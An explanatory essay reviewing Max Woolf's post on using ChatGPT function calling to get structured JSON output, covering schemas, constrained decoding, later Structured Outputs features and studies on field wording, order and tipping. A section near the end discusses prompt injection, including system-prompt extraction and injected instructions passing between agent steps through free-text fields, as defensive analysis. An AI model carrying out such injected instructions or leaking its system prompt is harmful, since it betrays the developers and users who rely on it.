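# Max Woolf's "Pushing ChatGPT's Structured Data Support To Its Limits"

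## The post and the feature it tested

Max Woolf is a data scientist who worked with language models at BuzzFeed and releases open-source software for them. In December 2023 he published *Pushing ChatGPT's Structured Data Support To Its Limits*, a hands-on blog post about "function calling", a feature that OpenAI had added six months earlier to the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI presented it mainly as a way to connect a model to outside software. Woolf argues that its real value lies in a simpler use, which is having the model fill in a set of fields that the developer defines.

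Woolf also makes the stronger claim that a well-designed form should improve the content of a reply as well as its layout. He argues that the names of the form's fields, their short descriptions and above all their order work as instructions to the model. He calls this "prompt engineering all the way down", where prompt engineering means wording a request so that a model responds well.

The post opens with an example in which Woolf asked ChatGPT to summarise the post itself as bullet points, a social media blurb, categories and search keywords. The ordinary reply was a page of text that somebody would have to copy out piece by piece. He then supplied a form, along with new standing instructions that cast the model as an expert copyeditor, and got back four named fields that a program could store directly in a database. He also thought the writing was much better, but he had changed the instructions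 and the form together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to any improvement.

### Tokens, prompts and schemas

All of this happens through OpenAI's paid API (application programming interface), which lets a program exchange text with the model without the chat window. A request usually contains a user message, which holds the question, and a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The default system prompt is roughly "You are a helpful assistant," but a developer can replace it with a persona (Woolf suggests Ronald McDonald) or a rule, such as replying only in emoji.

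The model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The documentation for Woolf's *simpleaichat* package on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of California and produces "The", then "The capital", then "The capital of", and so on. Woolf bases his ideas about the order of fields on the fact that each new token depends on everything before it, including the reply so far, and that the model cannot go back and revise a token.

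At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A setting called temperature controls how the system chooses among them. At a temperature of 0, it always takes the most probable token, so the same request gives more or less the same reply. At higher temperatures, it chooses less probable tokens more often, so the replies vary.

The forms use JSON, a plain-text format that stores data as named fields with values. For example, `{"location": "Boston, MA"}` is complete JSON with one field, and any program can read the city from it without interpreting a sentence. A schema describes which fields the JSON must have and what type each must be (text, a whole number, a list), and is written in a standard called JSON Schema. The developer can add a field description to any field to explain in ordinary words what belongs there.

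### The weather example

OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced function calling on 13 June. OpenAI had fine-tuned new versions of GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo to detect when a user's request needs a function in the developer's own code, and to reply with JSON that fits that function's schema without running the function themselves.

In the standard example, a user asks what the weather is like in Boston. The current weather isn't in a model's training data, so the developer describes a function called `get_current_weather`, with two fields.

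| Field | Type | Description | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| `location` | text | the city and state, with San Francisco as a sample | yes |
| `unit` | "celsius" or "fahrenheit" | none | no |

The exchange then takes three steps:

1. The developer's program sends the user's question and the schema to the model, which replies with the location as JSON.
2. The program looks up Boston with a weather service and gets back, say, 22 degrees Celsius and sunny. OpenAI has no part in this step.
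3. The program sends those figures to the model, which words a reply for the user: it is sunny in Boston, at 22 degrees.

Woolf uses only the first and last steps of this process. Extracting the location into a form is what he calls structured output, and writing a prose reply from a completed form is structured input. He doesn't need the weather lookup or want the model to choose among functions, so he lists a single function in the API request and sets a parameter that requires the model to use it. The function has no code behind it and serves only as a heading for the form. His program treats the arguments that the model returns as the finished answer.

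He calls this "structured data", a phrase he took from OpenAI's announcement, which listed extracting structured data from text as one of three sample uses. Its example was a function that pulls people's names, birthdays and locations out of a Wikipedia article. Other developers immediately saw this use too. On 14 June 2023 the programmer Simon Willison, in *Example of OpenAI function calling API to extract data from LAPD newsroom articles*, drew attention to code by Kyle McDonald that used a schema to collect facts from police news and ignored the function calls. That summer, Woolf was already describing structured input and output as the "real benefit" of the feature in his own documentation. The basic idea was therefore six months old when the post came out, and it wasn't only his. The newer part is his claim that the wording and order of a schema steer the model, along with the demonstrations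 he offers for it.

OpenAI had already released a possible alternative to the technique in November 2023. JSON mode makes the output valid JSON but doesn't hold it to a particular schema. Woolf saw little point in it, because the developer has to mention JSON in the system prompt and should also name the fields there, or the model will generate its own. A developer who does all that might as well write a schema.

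### Woolf's objections to function calling

Woolf's complaint is partly about the name. He searched for "function calling" as a term in AI and found nothing earlier than OpenAI's announcement, although the procedure was older. The ReAct paper had described a model that alternates between reasoning and using tools such as a search engine, and two popular software libraries, LangChain and AutoGPT, had spread the pattern. Woolf suspects that OpenAI wanted a more distinctive label for the same thing. He sees a hint of this in OpenAI's switch in November from its original parameter to one called `tool_choice`, which matches LangChain's vocabulary. This is guesswork about motives, and he half concedes that it may sound snide. He makes a better practical point that someone who wants structured data from a model has little reason to look under "function calling".

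In a footnote, Woolf raises a separate objection to the intended use. Letting the model select the tool saves the developer the API call otherwise needed to choose one, but the developer has to trust a black box to select correctly, can't debug it when it goes wrong, and becomes more dependent on OpenAI. Woolf thinks the saved call isn't worth these drawbacks. His own package made the extra call and had the model reply with the number of a tool. Willison (2023), in *simpleaichat*, admired the trick that kept the reply to a single numeral.

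Woolf's complaint about debugging is fair up to a point. A developer who uses function calling sees which function the model chose, but not the text that OpenAI builds from the schemas and shows to the model, so it is hard to work out why the model chose the wrong one. However, that text is also hidden when a developer forces one function, as Woolf's own method does, and he admits that nobody outside OpenAI knew how ChatGPT had learned to handle JSON Schema. Lock-in also counts against his method about as much as against OpenAI's, since both use the same parameters. It is less of a worry for either use because, by his account, Anthropic and Google were already adopting the workflow under the same name. Forcing one function does remove the risk that the model selects the wrong one.

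### Pydantic and simpleaichat

JSON Schema comes from databases and web services, and it is tedious to write by hand. Woolf, whose comment on the weather schema is "Ew," generates his schemas with Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types and can turn those declarations into a schema. The developer writes a short class, which defines a kind of object, with one line for each field.

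His first example is a class called `answer_question`. It has a whole-number field, `answer`, and a text field, `ones_name`, for the name of the answer's last digit. Four lines of Python become eighteen lines of schema. Woolf then asked gpt-3.5-turbo how many miles it is from San Francisco to Los Angeles and received:

`{"answer": 382, "ones_name": "two"}`

The distance was one mile off the driving distance he had looked up, and the last digit of 382 is indeed two.

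Woolf's own Python package, simpleaichat, turns the class into an API request. It uses the class's name as the function name and the class's one-line summary as the function's description, and it removes a redundant field that Pydantic adds. Woolf discloses his interest in the package and says in a footnote that the post isn't a covert advertisement. According to its GitHub *Releases* page, the package added schema support on 19 June 2023, six days after OpenAI's announcement.

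At the end of the post, he promised to keep simpleaichat up to date as techniques for generating text changed, but he did not. The latest version, 0.2.2, dates from 24 July 2023, five months before the promise. Enterprise DNA's *SimpleAIChat* entry, a directory listing with GitHub figures from November 2026, still gives 0.2.2 as the current version. It lists 50 open issues and no code changes for 869 days, so the last change was in early July 2024.

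Even before the post, users had asked on GitHub whether simpleaichat was abandoned. In November 2023, Woolf (2023), in *Please Don't Ask if an Open Source Project is Dead*, called such questions rude and explained that he had kept the package's scope narrow so that he could take breaks. He also opened a notice saying that the package was in active development. A 2024 snapshot of Ecosyste.ms' *minimaxir/simpleaichat issues and pull requests* lists that notice as still open, along with his own request to add support for Anthropic's Claude 3. This doesn't affect the post's argument, because the technique needs only a schema and an API that accepts one, but readers who want to try the examples now should probably write the requests directly.

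### How he tested it

Woolf shows one request and one reply at a time and comments on the result. He ran most of the demonstrations on gpt-3.5-turbo, which he calls "weak", because of its low cost. OpenAI's June price was $0.0015 per thousand input tokens and $0.002 per thousand output tokens. On launch day Willison (2023), in *OpenAI: Function calling and other API updates*, put the price of the model's long-context version at a tenth of GPT-4's, and the standard version cost half as much as the long-context one. If a good schema could get useful work out of a model this cheap, the saving would be large. A schema can also lower the cost by shortening the reply. When Woolf asked for Python code through a schema with a single field for code, he got the code without the explanation that ChatGPT normally adds.

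Woolf switched to GPT-4 Turbo for two brainteasers near the end of the post because the elaborate schema gave unstable results on the smaller model. He also tried Mistral 7B, a small open model, on his own computer.

Woolf published the notebooks (files that keep code together with its output) behind the structured data examples, so anyone can see exactly what he sent. Rerunning them later could use a different model, because his code requests plain `gpt-3.5-turbo`. According to OpenAI's announcement, a generic name like this points to the newest version, and only a dated name stays fixed.

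The bigger limitation is that Woolf reports no repeated trials. He set the temperature to 0 to make the output consistent, which is sensible in a tutorial, but each result is still one reply to one wording, and a trivial change to the prompt can alter it. Showing that a field description or a change of order helps in general would require asking many questions with and without the change and counting the right answers. Woolf gives only a few side-by-side comparisons, which are good evidence that a technique can work but weak evidence of how often it works or which ingredient is responsible. To his credit, he also prints failures, including an incorrect multiplication and a schema that Mistral 7B did not follow at all.

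### Who noticed

Willison recommended the post on 21 December 2023, in a short entry on his link blog under the same title. He called function calling "a misnamed feature" that lets a developer "semi-guarantee" the shape of the output. He praised Woolf's use of schemas to make a model reason before it answers, and accepted that schemas have a limited use against prompt injection (text in a model's input meant to replace the developer's instructions). He was hardly an independent judge, since Woolf thanks him for comments on a draft and he had been recommending both simpleaichat and the use of schemas for extraction since June. The site Baoyu carries a complete Chinese translation, including the footnotes, titled *探索 ChatGPT 结构化数据支持的极限*.

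The post also appeared on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, as item 38782678. On 27 December, one reader, comex (2023), published a benchmark that times the palindrome-checking code from Woolf's examples and has the thread's address at the top. A minor demonstration, in which Woolf promised the model a $500 tip for following instructions, may have drawn the most argument. Two months later, in *Does Offering ChatGPT a Tip Cause it to Generate Better Text?*, Woolf (2024) called the demonstration "very controversial", linked to Hacker News, and tested tips separately.

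## Whether the output keeps to the schema

Woolf writes that language models have become good enough to maintain a JSON schema "extremely well". He concedes, however, that OpenAI doesn't force the reply to match the schema or even to be valid JSON, and that this can cause problems at higher temperatures. Even if a model usually followed the schema, a developer in December 2023 therefore had to plan for the occasional broken reply.

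Woolf guesses that OpenAI added the schema to the system prompt with an instruction to follow it. If so, the model could still generate any token at any step. One stray token can make JSON unreadable, and stray tokens are more likely at a high temperature. The risk also grows with the length of the reply. If each token had a 0.1% chance of breaking the format, about 18% of 200-token replies would break.

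Every reply from OpenAI's models that Woolf prints alongside its schema matches that schema. The two brainteasers are the most impressive cases, because his system prompt contradicted his schema. The prompt told GPT-4 Turbo to finish with a "FinalAnswer", which isn't in the schema, and to note whether each thought was relevant, which the schema has no field for. Both times, the model used only the schema's fields.

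These schemas were fairly small, though, and models do much worse on harder ones. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 schemas from real software and had Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open model, fill them in without enforcement. Its output was valid for 90% of the schemas written for function calling, 65% of the easy ones from the code-sharing site GitHub, 38% of the medium ones and 13% of the hard ones. GPT-3.5 would probably have scored higher, but Woolf's examples are all at the easy end of this range.

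### The Mistral test

Woolf tried one model outside OpenAI, a compressed version of Mistral 7B, because he had heard that Mistral 7B handled structured data as well as ChatGPT. He set the temperature to 0 and pasted the schema into the system prompt under the sentence "Your response must follow this JSON Schema", as he imagined OpenAI did. The output followed the schema from his distance question, giving 383 miles and "three". It did not follow the palindrome schema at all, which asks for code and then an optimised version of it.

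Woolf concludes that the approach may work only for simple schemas unless the model has been trained for it. But the schema that failed was about as simple as the one that worked, with two fields and no nesting in each. The task may have mattered more, though one attempt at each task isn't enough to tell. Chat models normally answer a coding question with a block of code and an explanation, and the model could have followed that habit instead of the instruction.

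### Range limits that Pydantic doesn't recognise

Woolf recommends the keywords `min_value` and `max_value` for limiting whole numbers, and uses them in the brainteaser schema to keep a score between 1 and 10. Neither is a Pydantic keyword. Pydantic's *Fields* lists the range keywords as `ge` (greater than or equal to), `le` (less than or equal to), `gt` (greater than) and `lt` (less than). The source code on that page shows that Pydantic gives a deprecation warning for an unknown keyword and copies the keyword into the schema unchanged.

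Pydantic converts the limits it recognises into standard JSON Schema keywords. For example, a field for numbers no greater than zero gets `"maximum": 0`. Woolf limited the score with `max_value`, which is not a keyword in the standard, so his limit was only a hint to the model. A program that checked the reply against his class would have accepted a score of 50. This did no visible harm, because the field description also asked for a score from 1 to 10 and the model gave 9 and 10. Pydantic does recognise his other keywords, `min_length` and `max_length`.

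### How constrained decoding works

Woolf saw little use for JSON mode but was more hopeful about llama.cpp, free software for running models on one's own hardware. It had popularised "grammars", rules that limit what the model can generate. This technique, called constrained decoding, blocks invalid tokens instead of asking the model to avoid them.

The software first converts the schema into a grammar. Then, at each step, it works out which tokens could validly follow the output so far and sets the probability of every other token to zero. The system then picks from the remaining tokens as usual. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) uses the example of a schema with a single required field, a number called `value`. Generation could go like this:

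| Output so far | Examples of allowed tokens | Examples of blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | `{` or `{"` | `Sure`, `7` |
| `{"val` | `ue` | `{`, `id` |
| `{"value":` | a space, a minus sign, `7` | a quotation mark, which would begin a text value |
| `{"value": 7` | another digit, a decimal point, `}` | a comma, which would begin a second field |
| `{"value": 7}` | the token that ends the reply | any further text |

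Suppose the model gives `Sure` a probability of 60%, `{` 30% and `{"` 5%, with the rest spread over other invalid tokens. After the software removes the invalid tokens, `{` rises to about 86% and `{"` to about 14%. Raising the temperature can change these two probabilities but can't make the model output `Sure`, so Woolf's worry about high temperatures no longer applies to the format.

OpenAI uses a context-free grammar, which can describe structures nested to any depth, such as the parts of a web page. Some other tools use finite-state machines, which can't keep track of unlimited nesting because they have a fixed number of states. Woolf's schemas would work with either.

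Woolf also expected grammars to slow generation, which was true of llama.cpp but not of the technique in general. On function-calling schemas, Geng and colleagues measured a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token for an unconstrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 30.0 with llama.cpp's grammars and 6.4 with a library called Guidance. When the schema allows only one continuation, such as the rest of a field name, Guidance can fill it in without running the model for each token. The benchmark is part of the Guidance project, so Geng and colleagues had an interest in the result, but this explanation for its speed is plausible.

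### Structured Outputs

OpenAI added constrained decoding to its API on 6 August 2024 under the name Structured Outputs. A developer could add `strict: true` to a function's schema and get a reply that matched the schema. This worked even on the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo.

In OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, the June 2023 GPT-4 scored below 40% without enforcement, so Woolf's "extremely well" was too generous for schemas of this kind. A new version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to understand such schemas, scored 93%, and constrained decoding raised this to 100%. Training accounted for most of the improvement, but without constrained decoding, developers would still need code to handle the 7% of replies that broke the schema.

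A second form of the feature let developers attach a schema to the reply without defining a function. Willison covered the launch in *OpenAI: Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* and mentioned that one of his own tools already defined a function he did not intend to run. He also quoted Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who said that developers no longer had to "pretend" to be writing a function. This was close to Woolf's complaint about the name. OpenAI's Python library also began accepting Pydantic classes directly, which made that part of simpleaichat unnecessary.

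The guarantee came with limits:

- OpenAI supported only part of JSON Schema, and every field had to be a required one.
- The first request with a new schema was slow, typically by up to 10 seconds and sometimes by a minute, while OpenAI prepared the grammar.
- The model could still refuse an unsafe request, or run out of tokens before finishing the JSON.
- The guarantee didn't hold when the model called several functions at once.

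Sanders added that failures would be rarer but "more catastrophic". A model that goes wrong can keep producing technically valid output without ever closing the object, so the developer has to wait until it reaches the token limit and pay for every token. In October 2026, a thread about endless newline characters was still active on OpenAI's developer forum.

The restriction to part of JSON Schema ruled out many schemas at first. In the tests by Geng and colleagues, OpenAI accepted 89% of the function-calling schemas but only 30% of the easy GitHub ones and 9% of the hard ones. Google's Gemini accepted 86% of the function-calling schemas and 8% of the easy GitHub ones. When OpenAI accepted a schema, the output matched it 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the collection. Rejecting a schema at the outset is inconvenient but safer than accepting it and then producing output that breaks it.

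### What the companies enforce in 2026

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation from November 2025 shows that the company started a public beta of constrained decoding that month. The feature is now generally available. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current guides, both titled *Structured outputs*, differ on several things that Woolf's schemas specify.

| Request in Woolf's schemas | Does OpenAI enforce it? | Does Anthropic enforce it? |
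|---|---|---|
| A score from 1 to 10 | Yes, with the standard keywords | No |
| A list of at least five items | Yes | No, only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| One of two allowed words | Yes | Yes, apart from capital letters |
| A field that the model may omit | No, but the model can fill it with an empty value, `null` | Yes, for up to 24 fields |
| A choice among several sub-forms | Yes, except at the top level | Yes, for up to 16 fields |

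Where Anthropic doesn't enforce a limit, its Python library moves the limit into the field description as a hint to the model, much as in Woolf's method. The library then checks the reply for violations. Both companies return an error for schema features they don't support, so a keyword like `min_value` would now probably cause an error instead of passing unnoticed.

Google has also widened its support since the 2025 benchmark. According to *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, all active Gemini models accept JSON Schema, including number ranges, choices among sub-schemas, and schemas that refer to themselves. In *Structured outputs*, Google promises replies that adhere to the developer's schema.

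Even with enforcement, Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt that explains the expected format, which is roughly what Woolf guessed OpenAI was doing in 2023. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the output can still break the schema if the model refuses or reaches the token limit. There may also be bugs. In another October 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that a strict schema had no effect on requests running in the background.

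OpenAI has since come to agree with Woolf about JSON mode, and now recommends Structured Outputs instead wherever a model supports it. In JSON mode, the API returns an error if the word "JSON" doesn't appear somewhere in the conversation, because without an instruction to produce JSON, the model may generate whitespace until it reaches the token limit.

### Valid form, wrong content

Constrained decoding can ensure that a field contains a whole number, but not that it contains the correct one. In the failed multiplication in Woolf's post, for example, the model returned -71,929 instead of -72,029, but the output was still valid.

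In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) measured how large this gap can be. Li gave four open models 300 restaurant orders and asked for each order as JSON. Some orders were ordinary, while others included items that weren't on the menu or that conflicted with the customer's allergies. Li ran every order twice at a temperature of 0, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the schema also enforced. A reply counted as fully correct only if it accepted, queried or rejected the order correctly and got every item, change and dietary restriction exactly right.

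| Model | Valid form: prompt only → enforced | Fully correct: prompt only → enforced | Unsafe acceptances when enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% → 100% | 83.0% → 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% → 100% | 31.7% → 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% → 100% | 31.3% → 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% → 100% | 0.0% → 2.0% | 41.7% |

Enforcing the schema fixed all of Llama's invalid forms, but the rise in fully correct orders was small enough that it could be due to chance. Enforcement also made "unsafe acceptances" somewhat rarer for Llama and Gemma. These are orders that the model accepted but should have stopped, such as when Gemma accepted satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. Qwen made a more ordinary mistake when a customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, and it put avocado in both.

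The menu and orders are artificial, and the scoring is strict enough that leaving out a default size counts as a failure, so Gemma's score of 2.0% doesn't mean that 98% of its orders would have harmed or even annoyed anyone. The two larger models, GPT-OSS and Qwen, produced valid forms every time without enforcement, which supports Woolf's optimism about modest schemas. But a developer who tested only for valid JSON would have rated them equally good.

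Li advises developers to check each order against the menu and safety rules before carrying it out and, if a check fails, to stop and ask the customer. The schema can cause errors if it gives the model no way to answer "don't know". OpenAI warns that a model will try to fill in the schema even when the input is unrelated, and may invent values. It suggests telling the model to return empty values in such cases.

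### Prompt injection

Woolf suggests that a schema is an "additional defense" against prompt injection, including attempts to reveal a secret system prompt, because it is hard to make ChatGPT ignore its schema. He doesn't test this. In *Pushing ChatGPT's Structured Data Support To Its Limits*, Willison agreed only for "certain subsets of attacks", and he counted function calls among the targets that worried him most. If a program acts on a model's arguments, anyone who can influence those arguments can influence the program. Woolf's method runs no function, which removes the most direct danger, but a program may still act on the values later.

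How much a schema helps depends on what its fields allow. The weather example's `unit` field allows only "celsius" or "fahrenheit", so with constrained decoding it can't contain a system prompt, whatever the input. The `code` field in Woolf's palindrome schema accepts any text, so a reply that contained the whole system prompt would still be valid. Woolf's claim is right about narrow fields and mostly wrong about free text, though in 2023 OpenAI didn't enforce even the narrow fields. A narrow field can still hold the wrong value, which is serious if the two choices are "approve" and "reject".

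The same applies to agents, which are systems where a model carries out a task over several steps. Google promotes structured outputs as a way to format one agent's output as another's input. The security company Snyk recommends enforcing schemas during generation to reduce an agent's attack surface, the ways malicious input can affect it. A free-text field can carry someone else's instructions into the next step, so it makes sense to pass numbers, dates and fixed choices between steps where possible.

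OpenAI's *Safety best practices* also recommends limiting the length of user input, to help avoid prompt injection, and the length of output, to reduce misuse. None of these measures is enough by itself. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* still calls defending against such attacks an industry-wide challenge, and the company combines several layers of protection, beginning with the model's safety training.

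## What names, descriptions and incentives do

Woolf claims that a schema works as a prompt through its names, descriptions, types and lists of allowed values. He calls a field's name "itself a strong hint".

Woolf's distance schema gave the model a second task. The user's message didn't mention digits, so the model can only have learned from the schema to put "two" in the `ones_name` field. The schema also required the answer to be a whole number, so the model returned a bare number, where a chat reply would normally be a sentence.

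The name `ones_name` and the description "Name of the ones digit of the answer" carry almost the same information, and Woolf never removed one or made them disagree, so we can't tell which one led the model to fill in the field correctly. Even with both, the model wrongly wrote "miles" in that field when he swapped the order of the fields.

### How a schema reaches the model

Woolf guessed correctly that OpenAI put the schema in the system prompt, but he was wrong about the text. He could have checked the location in OpenAI's documentation, which already covered it. A June 2023 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to calculate the tokens when using function call*, quotes the documentation as saying that functions go into the system message "in a syntax the model has been trained on". That sentence is still in OpenAI's current guide, *Function calling*.

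The syntax became public in August 2025, when OpenAI published a guide to the prompt format of gpt-oss, its family of models with downloadable weights. The format turns a schema into something like TypeScript, a programming language, and puts it in the message that holds the developer's instructions. Going by the weather function in OpenAI's example, Woolf's distance schema would look roughly like this:

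```
// Returns an answer to a question the user asked.
type answer_question = (_: {
// Answer to the user's question.
answer: number,
// Name of the ones digit of the answer.
ones_name: string,
}) => any;
```

Each field description becomes a comment above its field, and the type follows the name. If a field has a list of allowed values, such as "celsius" and "fahrenheit", the list replaces the type. The example has no command like the one Woolf imagined, presumably because the models were trained to use such definitions.

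Developers on the forum had worked out nearly the same text for the June 2023 models, so gpt-3.5-turbo probably received something similar. This gives Woolf's claim a plausible mechanism, because the model processes names, types and descriptions as ordinary text before it writes anything, just as it does the rest of the system prompt. Developers therefore also pay for the schema as input on every request, so a long description adds a small cost.

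In 2023, though, some of the schema never reached the model. According to *How to calculate the tokens when using function call*, OpenAI's conversion kept types, allowed values, default values and most descriptions. Without warning, it dropped examples, titles, most limits on values, and any description inside a nested object. CGamesPlay, a developer who published code for reproducing the conversion, later found that it had changed so that titles and numerical limits reached the model but lists of allowed values did not. A developer could therefore write a hint that the model never saw, or lose one when OpenAI changed the conversion.

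OpenAI agrees with Woolf about wording. Its guide recommends clear names and detailed descriptions, and suggests checking whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the information given to the model (the "intern test"). Without the description, an intern would probably have to ask what `ones_name` meant. The advice deserves some weight because OpenAI trained the models, but the guide includes no measurements.

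### The multiplication

Woolf also suggests that typed input can improve an answer. He tests this with 223 × −323, which equals −72,029. He reports that ChatGPT answers −72,229 every time he asks the plain question.

He then defined a schema with two whole numbers, `value_a` and `value_b`, and an operator, `op`, which had to be one of the four arithmetic signs. Instead of a question, the model received the completed form:

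`{"value_a": 223, "value_b": -323, "op": "*"}`

This time gpt-3.5-turbo replied with a sentence giving the correct product. Woolf then kept the typed input and also asked for output in his distance schema. The model returned −71,929, which was wrong, though it correctly named that number's last digit as "nine". Woolf suggests that the combination of schemas may have been too complex for the model, and adds that typed input works less well with larger numbers.

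One sum can't show that typed input helps. All three answers lie within 300 of each other and end in 29, so the model was close every time, and a small change to the prompt could have made its answer right or wrong. Woolf would have needed to test many different sums in both formats. If the model got 40% of sums right with plain questions and 50% with typed input, for example, it would take nearly 400 sums in each format to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

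Even a reliable improvement wouldn't show that the types caused it, because the typed version also replaced the question with labelled values and added a function description about answering a maths equation. The two typed runs also differed in that the model restated both numbers before giving the product in the correct reply, but had to start with the answer in the JSON reply.

Developers have little practical reason to do this for arithmetic, because a program that has already stored two numbers and an operator can do the multiplication. OpenAI's guide also advises developers to use code where possible.

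### Definitions in the schema or in the prompt

A much better test of field descriptions appeared in August 2026. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) describes a classifier that kept putting short keyword searches into a category meant for full questions. The category definitions were in the schema. Rewriting the definition didn't help, but moving the same text to the system prompt did. Lin then set out to measure how much the location of a definition matters.

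The task was to sort 48 short workplace messages by the structure of their argument. The four categories, with 12 messages each, were a conclusion followed by a reason, a reason followed by a conclusion, a conclusion with no reason, and a reason with an unstated conclusion. The first category includes "We should cancel the launch. The servers can't handle the load." Lin called the categories *tomil*, *varek*, *selmo* and *drava* so that a model had to use the definitions instead of guessing from the names.

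Lin tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, four of them at two reasoning settings, for a total of ten configurations. Each configuration went through the messages five times in every condition. The definitions appeared word for word in the schema, the system prompt or the user's message. In another condition, the system prompt had the correct definitions, but the schema gave each label the definition of a different label.

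| Model and reasoning setting | Schema | System prompt | User's message | Correct system prompt, wrong schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, none | 77.1% | 89.6% | 74.6% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4, none | 80.0% | 91.3% | 68.3% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, none | 53.8% | 52.5% | 58.8% | 7.1% |
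| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 82.9% | 83.8% | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 81.7% | 83.3% | 78.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, none | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium | 97.9% | 98.8% | 97.9% | 94.2% |

The results here support Woolf's basic claim. Without definitions, nine of the ten configurations scored between 21% and 33%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The tenth, GPT-4.1, scored 46%, apparently because it used only two of the labels and happened to be right fairly often. Putting the definitions in the schema improved every score, and GPT-5.5 without reasoning rose from 28% to 100%. Since the labels were meaningless, the improvement must have come from the descriptions.

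The experiment provides less evidence about names, because Lin deliberately made them useless. But Lin found that on many tasks more ordinary than this one, the models did almost perfectly wherever the definitions were placed, because they could already infer what the categories meant. Familiar category names may well have helped them do so, though this evidence is indirect.

The system prompt was clearly better than the schema for only two configurations, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning, by 12.5 and 11.3 points. I would not rely much on the exact sizes, since 12.5 points is only six messages out of 48. Running the same messages five times shows that the result is repeatable for those messages, but not that it would hold for others.

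The format of the definitions may also matter more than their location. When Lin kept them in the system prompt but wrapped them in JSON, GPT-5.4 without reasoning fell from 91.3% to 78.8%, slightly below its score with the schema. GPT-4.1 fell from 89.6% to 82.9%, about half as far as it fell with the schema. Formatting could explain much of the difference for these two models, though Lin treats it as a minor effect.

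The conflict results are larger and less likely to be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 7.1% with the wrong schema. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so Haiku was mostly following the wrong definitions. GPT-5.5 followed the correct ones most of the time, but lost about a quarter of its accuracy. It had scored 100% with the definitions in either place, so ordinary testing would not have revealed this problem to a developer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed.

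Lin recommends keeping each definition in a single source, so the prompt and schema can't become inconsistent, and using the system prompt by default. Developers can also run the normal and conflicting conditions on their own model, which took fewer than 100 requests in Lin's setup. This advice seems sensible, although adding a reasoning field improved accuracy more than moving the definitions did.

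These results all come from one small task with a single field. Lin's additional experiments with several fields found no reliable effect of placement in either direction. The task also used the most severe conflict possible, whereas a real schema is more likely to contain a slightly outdated description.

### The $500 tip

Woolf's system prompts often promise the model money. In his first example, the rules called for five emoji, and ChatGPT returned only one. When he also offered a $500 tip for following the rules, it returned all five. He compared the two prompts directly, but with only one reply to each, and any other added sentence might have had the same effect.

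The comedy dialogue doesn't even have a comparison. Woolf told gpt-3.5-turbo that it was a world-famous comedian, offered it $500 for every joke, and asked for a fight scene between Alice and Bob about Python and beach volleyball. The schema specified at least five lines, each with a `character` and a `text` field, and the model wrote eleven. Woolf's comment on the dialogue is that ChatGPT "really wanted those $500 tips".

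The scene's eleven lines satisfy the minimum of five, but Woolf didn't run the same request without the tip, so we can't tell whether the tip made the scene longer. The minimum may not have reached the model, since OpenAI's conversion dropped most limits of this kind in 2023. It also dropped descriptions inside nested objects, which would include those for `character` and `text`. If that happened here, the model filled in both fields correctly from their names and the rest of the prompt, which modestly supports Woolf's view that names are strong hints.

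Other evidence on tipping was mixed. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses* covered a study of 26 prompting tactics that reported improvements of up to 45% from tips. In February 2024, Woolf asked gpt-3.5-turbo for stories of exactly 200 characters, generating 100 stories for each tip or threat he tested. Some incentives brought the lengths closer to 200, but most of the differences could have been due to chance. He then had GPT-4 write articles under 100 combinations of incentives and grade the articles, and found no pattern. One of the best-scoring articles was written with neither a tip nor a threat. Woolf called the results inconclusive but kept a "strong hunch" that tips work.

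In *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested tips and threats on difficult exam questions and found that they generally had no significant effect on a model's overall score. But changing the prompt could greatly help or hurt performance on individual questions, and it was hard to predict which. A single example like the five emoji can therefore look convincing even if tipping doesn't help on average.

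## What the order of the fields does

Woolf considers the order of the fields more important than their names and descriptions. A model normally fills in the fields from top to bottom, so what it writes in one field can depend on the fields above it but not on those below, which it hasn't written yet. Woolf suggests using this to "seed information to the other fields".

Take a form with two fields, `reason` and `answer`. The probability of a completed form breaks down differently in each order:

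- Reason first: p(reason | question) × p(answer | question, reason)
- Answer first: p(answer | question) × p(reason | question, answer)

The model can base its answer on several hundred tokens of its own working if the reason field comes first, whereas a reason written after the answer can only justify what the model has already written. The model does some computation before every token, so an answer-first reply isn't a blind guess, but there is a limit to how much it can work out without writing anything down.

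### The swapped distance schema

Woolf's cleanest test of this is in a footnote. He swapped the two fields of his distance schema, so that gpt-3.5-turbo had to name the last digit of the answer before giving the answer. It returned:

`{"ones_name": "miles", "answer": 382}`

In the original order, ChatGPT had correctly written "two". Woolf changed only the order, which makes this the best-controlled comparison in the post, although it has only one reply for each order. The distance was 382 both times, so the swap harmed only the field that depended on it.

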